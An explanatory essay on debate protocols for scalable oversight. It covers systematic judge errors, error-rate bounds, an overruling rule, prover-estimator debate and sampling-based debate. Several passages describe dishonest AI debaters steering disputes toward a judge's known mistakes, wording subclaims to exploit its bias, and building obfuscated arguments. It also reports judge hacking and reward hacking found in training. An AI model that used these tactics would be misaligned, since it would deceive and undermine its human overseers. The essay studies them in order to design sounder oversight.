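With 101 raters, the majority is wrong on about one question in 77,000 if their errors are independent, but as often as a single rater if their errors are shared. A test with one rater per question can't distinguish independent errors from shared ones. Retesting the same people doesn't reveal a misconception either, because someone who holds one may give the same wrong answer each time.

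For example, raters might believe that any caffeine study with 10,000 participants is sound, even if it has no control group. A hundred more raters with the same belief would also approve such a study. To get the right answer, the verifier would have to ask a different question, such as whether the students' scores might have risen without caffeine.

A few such errors can change the outcome of a debate. Suppose every clause in the 1,000-clause law is sound, but the judge wrongly rejects a random 1 percent of sound clauses. Bob can then almost always find a clause to challenge that the judge will wrongly reject.

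In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how debate could work with an oracle that is wrong about some questions. Their theorem about random answers doesn't settle this. The law shows that the one-step protocols can fail even when the errors are scattered at random, so a solution needs new rules or a restriction on the task.

### A limit on how often the judge is wrong

In May 2025, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposed a way to state the problem. It models human judgment as a function

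$$H: X \to \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over answers. As in the oracle models, a procedure $M$ puts questions to the judge. Here $M$ also covers how developers train the judges and whether they hear counterarguments. A debate can only be as safe as a full run of $M$ with real human answers.

Ideally, $M$ would get around every systematic error by asking other questions, but that is a lot to demand. A more realistic starting point is a procedure that would be safe with an error-free judge but isn't safe with a real one. Designers can then look for an assumption about the judge's errors that would let them repair the procedure or change the rules of the debate. The post suggests this one:

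$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H \text{ is wrong on } x\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution over questions and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the judge is wrong on at most 1 percent of questions drawn from $\mu$. The assumption doesn't specify which questions the judge gets wrong, and the hope is that designers can deal separately with the ones they know about. The post doesn't define "wrong" for a judge whose answers vary. A natural reading is that the judge is wrong on a question when its most likely answer is false, since a majority vote can correct the other cases.

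An assumption of this kind has to satisfy both psychologists and theorists. It should be plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and useful for designing protocols.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

The proposed rule applies to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions, and whenever the judge is asked one of them, he may replace the judge's answer with any other. The set may contain at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions, as measured by $\mu$. Formally, Bob chooses a classifier $R: X \to \{0,1\}$ that outputs 1 for the questions whose answers he wants to overrule.

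Letting Bob replace a quota of the judge's answers protects against the judge's mistakes. If the assumption holds, the judge's real errors fit within that quota. If Alice's claim is false and she relies on those errors, Bob can replace exactly those wrong answers with the right ones. The debate then continues as if the judge had made no mistakes, and Alice loses if the original protocol was sound.

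According to the post, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. This means her conclusion must hold however Bob uses his quota.

This protection makes it harder for honest debaters to win. When Alice's claim is true, the judge's real mistakes may count against her, and Bob can falsify the answers to other questions. In the worst case, her argument has to hold even if the answers to a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the questions are wrong. Some true claims have no argument that strong, and Alice will lose when she defends them. The rule therefore suits claims that developers should reject when in doubt, such as the claim that a piece of code is safe to run.

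The guarantee is less clear for debaters with limited computing power, because they can only use sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. A misconception about large studies is easy to describe, but errors with no pattern might require a list far too long to write down. Irving, who published the post, expected that something meaningful would still hold, but wasn't confident.

### A frozen copy of Bob

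Bob can't simply write his classifier down, because it has to give a decision for every possible question. The proposed solution borrows from cross-examination and uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. The debaters receive the question under debate.
2. The protocol saves a snapshot of Bob's internal state. This is Cliff.
3. To find out whether Bob may overrule the judge on a question $y$, the protocol asks Cliff. It resets Cliff to the snapshot each time, so he has no memory of earlier questions.
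4. The protocol draws many questions from $\mu$ and checks that Cliff selects no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them.
5. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever the judge has to answer a question that Cliff selects, Bob supplies the answer instead.

Resetting Cliff keeps the rule consistent, because changed circumstances can't lead him to select a question in one part of the debate and decline it in another. The check in step 4 needs only Cliff's decisions, not human answers, so the protocol can use a very large sample. With a million draws, the protocol can estimate a 1 percent selection rate to within about 0.02 percentage points.

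Alice enters the debate after the snapshot, so she is supposed to know which questions Cliff will select and can choose an argument that avoids them. This is slightly easier than finding a single argument that survives every possible selection. But if Cliff selects the judge's real errors and Bob corrects them, Alice still can't win with a false claim.

Resetting has to remove everything Cliff has learned since the snapshot. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) formalize proofs in which the verifier can return an AI system to an earlier state. They emphasize that their guarantee fails if the system can keep notes in outside storage that the verifier doesn't reset. A version of Cliff with access to such storage could break the rule the same way.

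The bigger difficulty is that, before the debate starts, Cliff needs a sensible decision for every question that might come up. Bob could instead build his selection gradually as the debate moves from one subclaim to the next, but different parts of an argument may involve overlapping questions, so it is unclear how to divide the quota among the parts.

### Ordinary questions and debate questions

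The rule is incomplete without a choice of $\mu$. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally answer, or the distribution that trained debaters send to the judge. The judge's error rate may be very different on the two.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 10,000 of a million ordinary questions, all equally likely. A random audit would find an error rate of about 1 percent. But if Alice has learned which questions the judge gets wrong, and arranges her arguments so that every dispute ends on one of them, the judge is wrong in every debate, even though its answers haven't changed.

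| Debates that Alice steers to a bad question | Judge's error rate in debates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

Alice doesn't need much freedom to do this. If she can divide her argument in 100 ways that lead to unrelated final questions, there is a 63 percent chance that the judge is wrong on at least one of them. With 500 ways, the chance is over 99 percent. Training may also push her toward questions the judge gets wrong without her planning it, since a dishonest debater is rewarded when the judge errs in her favor.

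An unbounded Bob could use the overruling rule to stop her, because the 10,000 bad questions exactly fill his quota. But the rule can also make an honest Alice lose. If the questions that reach the judge all fall in a region that makes up less than 1 percent of $\mu$, Bob can overrule every answer, even when Alice is right and the judge agrees with her.

Measuring errors on the debaters' own questions avoids this mismatch. Developers can sample these questions by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. If they check 300 final questions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. However, further training changes which questions the debaters ask, and if a debater discovers a new weakness in the judge, the old sample is weak evidence about the new error rate. Whichever distribution developers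 choose, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* stresses that the bound on errors remains an assumption.

### Two objections to the rule

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$. Researchers can measure how often the judge is wrong only if they know the right answers, and they have no independent source for those answers on many important questions.

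Irving suggested two approaches. One is to put more resources into some answers, for example by giving a team of experts extra time, and compare them with the judge's usual answers. This gives some information about $\varepsilon$ if the researchers also know $\mu$, which Irving conceded is hard. The comparison can reveal mistakes caused by haste or lack of expertise, but not a misconception the experts share with the judge, because their answers would match.

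Irving also suggested that developers raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops making progress on the tasks they care about, and then lower it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to need it for many safety settings. It finds the most protection they can get while keeping debate useful, which may be less than they need. If debate stays useful only up to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 percent and the judge is wrong 2 percent of the time, developers would set $\varepsilon$ below the judge's error rate and wouldn't learn this from the procedure.

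Wei Dai also argued that Bob might be able to overrule all of the judge's answers relevant to a narrow question. In this analogy, the judge is an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can replace them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

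The same problem appears with a million questions and $\varepsilon = 1\%$. If the judge is asked one question about each study in a review of 400 caffeine studies, Bob's quota of 10,000 wrong answers is 25 times the number of questions in the review. Even if the judge's answers all favored Alice and a simple majority decided the claim, she would need at least 20,001 separate questions to be safe from him. In their definition of robustness, Chen and colleagues instead count wrong answers as a share of the questions that the computation itself asks, so 1 percent of this review is only four answers.

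Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate. Bob does so in the protocol with Cliff. Irving's reply addressed only the choice of $\varepsilon$.

Making Bob choose earlier would limit the damage. Suppose the million questions cover 2,500 topics, with 400 questions each. If Bob has to commit before he learns the topic, he can overrule all the answers on only 25 topics, or 1 percent. But he would also have to know the judge's mistakes on all 2,500 topics in advance, and if he used his quota to block true claims instead, some of those mistakes would go uncorrected.

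Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected to describing human error so simply. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes may be mostly random. Someone who manipulates people, for example with flattery, can produce errors in a chosen direction. In the model, $H$ depends only on the question, so it can reflect flattery in the question's wording, but not the judge's tiredness or the effect of the preceding hour of debate.

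### Bounding the errors in each check

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach in their 2026 paper on a person who questions a single AI system. Instead of one error rate for all questions, they use two bounds for each check:

- $q$ is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- $c$ is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

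In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Suppose a correctly executed check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person executes it correctly 90 percent of the time. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most $\bar q = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. The person starts with a score of 1, divides it by 0.55 after each passed check, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Accepting the claim only when the score reaches 20 keeps the risk of accepting a false claim at or below 5 percent.

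A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavorable bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The score for a false claim is limited in a similar way, because each check is at best a fair bet. This limit holds even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

Each additional check also puts true claims at risk, because the person could make a mistake. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that each check exposes a false claim half the time and that an honest system always answers adequately.

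| Chance of executing a check correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

The checks don't have to be independent. A person's mistake in one round can make a mistake in the next more likely, as long as both bounds still hold after every possible sequence of earlier events. If people become careless after five checks, the bound for the sixth has to allow for that.

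Whoever applies the method must supply the bounds. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an organizer checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing one of its $J$ requirements, chosen at random. If at least one requirement fails, the check finds a failure with probability at least $1/J$, so $q = 1 - 1/J$. This bound follows from the random choice, but how reliably the organizer compares the times can't be calculated in a similar way, so that bound has to come from evidence about people. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used only language models and don't estimate it.

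Systematic error makes the second bound much harder to justify. Suppose the organizer carries out 95 percent of checks correctly overall but always overlooks time zones. If the schedule's only conflict comes from a time zone, the organizer misjudges the one check that could reveal it. The bound $c$ must cover this check too, so $c$ must be zero. Then $\bar q = 1$, and passing a check provides no evidence. Using the 95 percent average instead would invalidate the guarantee.

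Limiting the human judge's error rate on every check, whatever came before it, is stricter than limiting the average error rate. An AI system can't get around this limit by steering the judge toward difficult checks, because the limit covers those too. But showing that people meet it is harder than showing that they are usually reliable.

### Errors that reviewers miss together

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can make systematic errors harder to find. It considers AI agents that do safety research and then help assess whether the next generation of agents is safe. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages mistakes that reviewers notice but not those they miss. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

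Suppose 1,000 pieces of work contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Suppose also that each round of training reduces each type of error by the share that reviewers catch.

| Rounds of training | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 53% |
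| 2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 77% |

The work improves, but less than reviewers would think. The errors they catch fall by 98 percent, while the errors they miss fall by only 59 percent. A catch rate measured before training would therefore greatly overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch afterwards. The outcome could be worse than in this example if agents learned new subtle errors that win approval.

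Bowkis and colleagues also warn about errors that occur together. They imagine ten research papers, each suggesting that a new AI system is safe. If each paper had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, their evidence could fail together about 5 percent of the time. Agents may make the same mistakes because they share weights, training data or a reward model. Human reviewers share biases, and research projects often use the same methods.

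Shared errors could also undermine the overruling rule. Bob can correct a mistake by the judge only if he recognizes it. If he learned about the subject from the same kind of people who judge the debates, he may share their misconceptions and leave the relevant questions out of his quota. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, he may also miss the flaws she misses.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine uncertain judgments whose errors are related. They also say these methods assume a person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask, but experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some subtasks. Dividing a task can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

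Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can settle but non-experts can't, and on research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ends. Both kinds of question would supply the right answers that Wei Dai found missing. Researchers would still have to show that the judge makes errors at a similar rate on questions that nobody can settle yet.

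### Do newer protocols solve the problem?

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol doesn't address systematic errors on leaves. When the debate reaches a leaf, Alice wins if her answer matches the oracle's and loses otherwise. An honest Alice therefore loses if the final question touches on a misconception of the oracle's that she doesn't share.

Guan and colleagues' protocol, from the same month, comes closer. Like Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols for $\varepsilon$-robust tasks, it checks a random sample of the oracle's answers. Before each question, the verifier returns the prover to an earlier state, so the prover can't adapt its answers to the other questions. The verifier needs about $1/\varepsilon$ oracle queries, and the guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

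A robust argument can also tolerate some systematic errors. Suppose a review of 400 caffeine studies would reach the same conclusion with up to 20 wrong judgments, and raters share a misconception that makes them misjudge eight of the studies. Those eight errors can't change the conclusion by themselves, but they leave a margin of only 12 for judgments the prover falsifies. To be safe, the verifier has to plan for a tolerance of 3 percent instead of 5, which means asking more questions.

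This works only if the misconception affects few of the judgments in the task, but systematic errors often affect many similar cases. If 160 of the 400 studies lack a control group and raters don't see this as a flaw, the review has eight times as many wrong judgments as it can tolerate. The prover can then reach a false conclusion even if it reports the raters' answers faithfully and passes every check.

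Guan and colleagues measured how many oracle queries the protocol's verifier needed, using a judge modeled on the one in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. For each image, the computation took a majority vote over the judge's verdicts on many views, each showing six random pixels. The verifier typically needed 74 to 80 queries, whether the vote covered 256 views or 67 million.

However, the researchers used only images for which a vote over 256 views gave the right digit by a wide margin. This excluded images that the judge systematically misread, for which more views would probably have confirmed the wrong answer. The views were also random, whereas debaters would have chosen them to influence the judge. The experiment therefore shows that checking a robust vote can take very few queries, but it doesn't test whether the method protects against a judge whose majority verdict is wrong.

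## How much can one wrong answer change the verdict?

How much harm one wrong answer does depends on how an argument combines its subclaims. If a conclusion needs all of 99 subclaims to be true, one false subclaim overturns it. If it needs only a majority, and 66 of the 99 seem true, it fails only if at least 17 of those 66 are actually false. Two recent debate protocols use this difference by favoring arguments that a few errors can't overturn, which lets Bob expose a false claim without knowing where the error is. But both assume that the judge always answers correctly, and even a 1 percent error rate could make developers reject almost every true claim.

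### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice supports a claim with several subclaims, supports each of those with several more, and continues until she reaches questions that a human judge can answer. Her argument is a tree with the original claim at the root and these questions at the leaves. If she divides each claim into $q$ subclaims over $d$ levels, the tree has $q^d$ leaves. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, there are 970,299 leaves, so the debaters explore only one path from the root to a leaf. In the original game, Bob has to choose a path that leads to a false leaf.

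Bob can't do this in an obfuscated argument, where both debaters know that a flaw exists and neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such arguments without secret primes. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, but a debater who is unsure about $A$ can't tell which. She then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 leaves is false.

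An honest argument can also have 1,024 leaves, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can insist that one is false and that he doesn't know which. A judge who checks a few leaves will probably find only true ones, whether or not one is false.

Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics puzzles they studied. Honest arguments about these puzzles were also long. In some examples, the judge had to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. They concluded that debate can support an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, so the argument has to be either small or robust enough that only many flaws together could make it wrong.

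### Measuring how sensitive a conclusion is

*Fractional block sensitivity*, written $\rho$, makes this idea of robustness precise. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims with the property that reversing all the answers in the set reverses the conclusion. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then $\rho$ is the smallest possible total weight:

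$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) also gives an equivalent definition that assigns weights to the blocks instead. The blocks containing any one subclaim can have a combined weight of at most 1, and $\rho$ is the largest total weight possible under this constraint.

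In the majority example, 66 of 99 papers support a claim. Changing the verdict requires reversing at least 17 of the 66, which leaves 49. A weight of $1/17$ on each supporting paper therefore gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, and the total is $66/17 \approx 3.9$. If all 99 subclaims have to be true, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so $\rho = 99$.

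| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that could reverse it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 99 in favor | 50 | about 2.0 |
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favor | 17 | about 3.9 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in favor | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 must be true, and all are | 1 | 99 |

The same rule can have a different $\rho$ for different answers. Suppose Alice argues that the law is unacceptable because clause 618 is bad, and says that the other clauses are fine. The only way to reverse her conclusion is to reverse her answer about clause 618, so $\rho = 1$.

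In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrive at the same quantity by asking how errors in probabilities spread. They call a way of combining subclaims *$\rho$-stable* if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. They show that a way of combining subclaims is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most $\rho$.

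For example, suppose all 99 clauses of a law are fine, but Bob says that exactly one is bad, with each equally likely. His probability for each clause is off by only $1/99$, yet he is completely wrong about whether the law is fine. To be as wrong about what the majority of papers support, he would have to say that at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers are false, which would make him wrong by at least $17/66$, or about 26 percentage points, on some paper.

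The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability and in the main theorem. The original definition limited Bob's error about each subclaim after every possible sequence of earlier answers. This left out errors that occur together. For example, if Bob claims that exactly one clause is bad and the first 98 turn out to be fine, he has to say that the last one is certainly bad. The original theorem also assumed that errors shrink by half at each level. The corrected definition limits only the overall probability of each subclaim, and under it errors need not shrink. If Bob assigns a 1 percent chance to a whole sensitive block being wrong, the conclusion also has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. So $\rho$ is at least 1 whenever some set of answers could reverse the conclusion.

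The Lipschitz constant $K$, from the protocol for random answers, is a similar measure, but it treats each answer as a separate draw. For the thousand-clause law, asking five raters about each clause lowered $K$ from 1,000 to about 17. If all the raters approve, the same change raises $\rho$ from 1,000 to about 1,667, because three false answers about one clause are enough to reverse the result.

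### Asking Bob for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob doesn't have to find the false subclaim. He says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
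3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws random answers with these probabilities and combines them into a yes or no for the claim.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with stakes $\rho$ times as high.
6. At a leaf, the judge's answer replaces the random result.

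The judge therefore answers one question, in the last round, and the protocol calculates all the earlier payoffs from Bob's probabilities. As in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the part of the argument that the judge reads. If Bob gives the leaf a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.1 if the judge says yes and loses 0.9 if the judge says no.

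Alice gains little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate will be off by only one percentage point. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error will probably fall to about 0.01 percentage points.

Honest arguments need to be stable because a dishonest Bob can also divide his error among many clauses. Suppose Alice correctly defends the law with 99 good clauses. Bob says that the law is certainly unacceptable, and then that exactly one clause is bad. The random result always agrees with his first statement, so Alice gains nothing in that round. Whichever clause she picks next, he is wrong by only $1/99$. In the majority example, Alice can pick an estimate that is wrong by at least 26 points. Because the stakes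 grow by a factor of $\rho$, her gain from catching him makes up for her losses in earlier rounds.

The corrected theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if her arguments are stable and she knows the answers to all her subclaims. If she is right about only a fraction of the questions, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to that fraction of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, plus an error term that he can shrink with more computation. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe.

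Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said that it didn't solve the examples she and Christiano had used when they first described the problem. She wanted to know how to recognize long, honest arguments in which every step matters. Prover-estimator debate gives up on many of these arguments instead of distinguishing them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that such arguments are mostly mathematical, in which case debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean and debate the rest.

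The protocol also needs each claim to have few subclaims, because the bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. The factor is 512 for three subclaims but has 90 digits for 99, so the theorem doesn't give Bob a practical way to estimate the truth of 99 papers.

### Sampling the subclaims that matter

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probability estimates with a weighted random draw. All parties agree in advance on how to combine subclaims and on a limit for $\rho$. Each round then has three steps:

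1. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't support what she said about the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates $\rho$ for her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
3. Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$, using the weights from the definition of $\rho$. The debate continues with Alice defending her answer to that subclaim.

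After $d$ rounds, the judge answers the leaf that the debate has reached, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

To see why this works, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers about the subclaims would reverse her conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most $\rho$. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. If this happens in every round, the debate reaches a leaf that Alice answered wrongly, which gives

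$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses with a false claim}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim in each run, although the tree may have 970,299 leaves. If every step needed all 99 subclaims to be true, the guaranteed chance would be 1 in 970,299, no better than picking a leaf at random. An honest Alice wins every run if she answers every subclaim correctly and passes the sensitivity test, so a developer can repeat the debate until a false claim would almost certainly have lost.

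Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or predict what the judge will say, but Alice still has to know the right answers.

Unequal weights are useful when an argument depends on one answer more than on the others. Suppose a caffeine review is positive only if exam scores count as learning and a majority of 99 studies found a benefit. Alice accepts exam scores and says that 66 studies found a benefit. The best weights are 1 for the definition of learning and $1/17$ for each of the 66 studies, so $\rho = 83/17 \approx 4.9$. Bob then picks the definition with probability $17/83$ and each of those studies with probability $1/83$. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, she is wrong about the definition or about at least 17 of the studies, so Bob has at least a 20 percent chance of picking an error.

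Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocol for robust tasks samples all answers equally, so it would need many more questions for this review. In Li and colleagues' protocol, each additional essential subclaim adds only 1 to $\rho$, so an argument can have a few of them but not a hundred.

### Why a cleverer search doesn't help

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is through questions. The proof combines an honest Bob and the judge into one checker, which sees the whole tree, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can ask $m$ questions in total. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and no two leaves contain the same question, then some other set of human answers would reverse the conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most $m\rho^{-d}$.

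In the example of the majority of papers, if the checker examines one of the 66 supporting papers, there must be a group of 17 that has at most a $17/66$ chance of including the paper it examines. If those 17 papers were false, the conclusion would be wrong, but the checker would usually find nothing wrong. Each level of the tree reduces its chance of finding an error by a similar factor. For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, a checker that is right at least 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 questions.

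The bound of 58 questions includes those that Bob answers by predicting a person's answer, so people don't necessarily have to answer all 58. In the transcript protocol, people answer only one question, but the debaters have to work through the entire tree.

The mathematics behind the bound is older than AI debate. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, studies a verifier that checks an input against a particular string by reading randomly chosen bits and rejecting if any differs. Li and colleagues note that the paper's theory leads to the same $\rho^d$ growth when the leaves are independent.

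Li and colleagues conclude that faster debate protocols need either more structure than a black box that answers questions, or a framework other than this type of recursive division. The methods behind IP = PSPACE use such structure, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that these methods could work for people, since someone would have to "read the code" of human judgment. A weaker assumption might be enough. If raters judge similar studies alike, for example, a checker could learn something about many leaves from one answer. Li and colleagues also suggest that a protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

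### When the judge makes random mistakes

Buhl and colleagues list stability and good human input as separate assumptions, but a less stable argument requires a more accurate judge. Neither protocol paper calculates the effect of judge errors, though the calculation is short for Li and colleagues' protocol.

Suppose the judge misjudges each leaf with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else. An honest Alice then loses a run with probability $\varepsilon$. If Alice defends a false claim, $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, Bob may reach a leaf that she answered wrongly in only one run out of 64. In that worst case, she loses a run with probability

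$$\frac{1}{64}(1-\varepsilon)+\frac{63}{64}\,\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon+\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{64}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $1/64$, or about 1.6 percent, honest and dishonest debaters lose almost equally often.

If a single loss is enough to reject a claim, even much rarer errors can cause true claims to be rejected. With a perfect judge, 442 runs expose a false claim with probability above 99.9 percent. But if the judge is wrong 1 percent of the time, an honest Alice loses at least one of 442 runs with probability $1 - 0.99^{442}$, or about 99 percent. The table uses $\rho^d \ln 1000$ runs, which is enough to reach 99.9 percent in each case.

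| $\rho$ | $d$ | Runs | True claims rejected if the judge errs 1% of the time | Error rate at which 5% of true claims are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 55 | 42% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 4 | 3 | 442 | 99% | 1 in 8,600 |
| 4 | 5 | 7,074 | nearly 100% | 1 in 138,000 |

One of the two remedies for random errors is for developers to ask five raters about each leaf and take a majority vote. This reduces a 1 percent error rate to about one in 100,000, so an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 442 runs only 0.4 percent of the time.

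Developers can also count losses instead of rejecting a claim after the first one. If the judge's error rate is 1 percent, an honest Alice loses 1 percent of runs and a dishonest one loses at least 2.5 percent. If developers run the debate 2,000 times and reject the claim after 33 losses, they have less than a 1 percent chance of a wrong decision in either case. However, they need to know the judge's error rate quite precisely. If it were actually 2.5 percent, they would reject most true claims.

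Prover-estimator debate is also sensitive to judge errors. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only $1/256$, or about 0.004. In the proof, she always bets that Bob's probability for a true leaf is too low. If Bob correctly gives the leaf a probability of 1 and the judge errs 1 percent of the time, she loses 0.01 on average, more than twice her guaranteed payoff. She could avoid this loss by not betting when Bob is right, but the proof would then have to cover a different strategy.

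Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, had noisy leaf judgments when they tried to train models with this protocol on reading-comprehension questions. Stronger models judged the leaves by majority vote. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed during training. Rewards were only weakly related to correctness, partly because subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the training method, not just to small models, and they recommend making leaf judgments reliable before training the debaters together. But their largest model had 8 billion parameters and their debates were shallow, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger debaters.

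### When debaters can aim for the judge's mistakes

Majority votes and loss counts don't help if the judge always misjudges the same leaves and a debater knows which ones. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1 percent of the 970,299 leaves, or about 9,700, scattered at random. In a tree of majority votes with 66 of 99 subclaims in favor at every step, these errors would almost never reverse a step, let alone the conclusion. But a dishonest Bob can choose subclaims that lead every run to one of the misjudged leaves, and an honest Alice then loses each time.

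A computer program could prevent this by making the draw itself, since the weights depend only on Alice's answers and the agreed rule. But then an honest Bob who knew where the error was could no longer go straight to it.

Alice can also protect herself if she knows which leaves the judge gets wrong. She gives the judge's answer on those leaves, and a majority of the others still supports her conclusion. But this makes her argument more sensitive. If she gives up one of 66 supporting subclaims, $\rho$ rises from $66/17$ to $65/16$, just above a limit of 4. She therefore needs arguments whose $\rho$ starts far enough below the limit to allow for such changes.

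Errors can reverse the conclusion if they are concentrated in certain parts of the tree. In the same tree, this takes 17 wrong subclaims at the top, 17 wrong subclaims under each of those, and 17 wrong leaves under each of those. That makes 4,913 wrong leaves, or about 0.5 percent of the total. This is half as many errors as in the scattered case, but they do far more damage because the protocol treats the wrong conclusion as correct. A limit on the total share of wrong answers doesn't distinguish the two cases.

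Alice may be able to produce such a pattern because she writes the subclaims. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined a judge who always finds claims with a positive tone more probable. Alice could word her subclaims to exploit this, and Bob would have to either disagree with the judge or give inconsistent probabilities. Irving replied that such a bias can make even the full computation unsafe.

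Training changes the debaters but not the judge, so strong debaters may learn to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes (*Research update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, 2026).

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports this effect in a single model trained on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models debated before the judge, accuracy rose along with the scores. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* also found that choosing the answers a judge scores highest can overfit to that judge, and that more rounds of debate reduce the problem. An opponent can therefore make a judge's fixed errors harder to exploit, at least on tasks where researchers can check the answers.

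## What if the judge weighs the whole debate?

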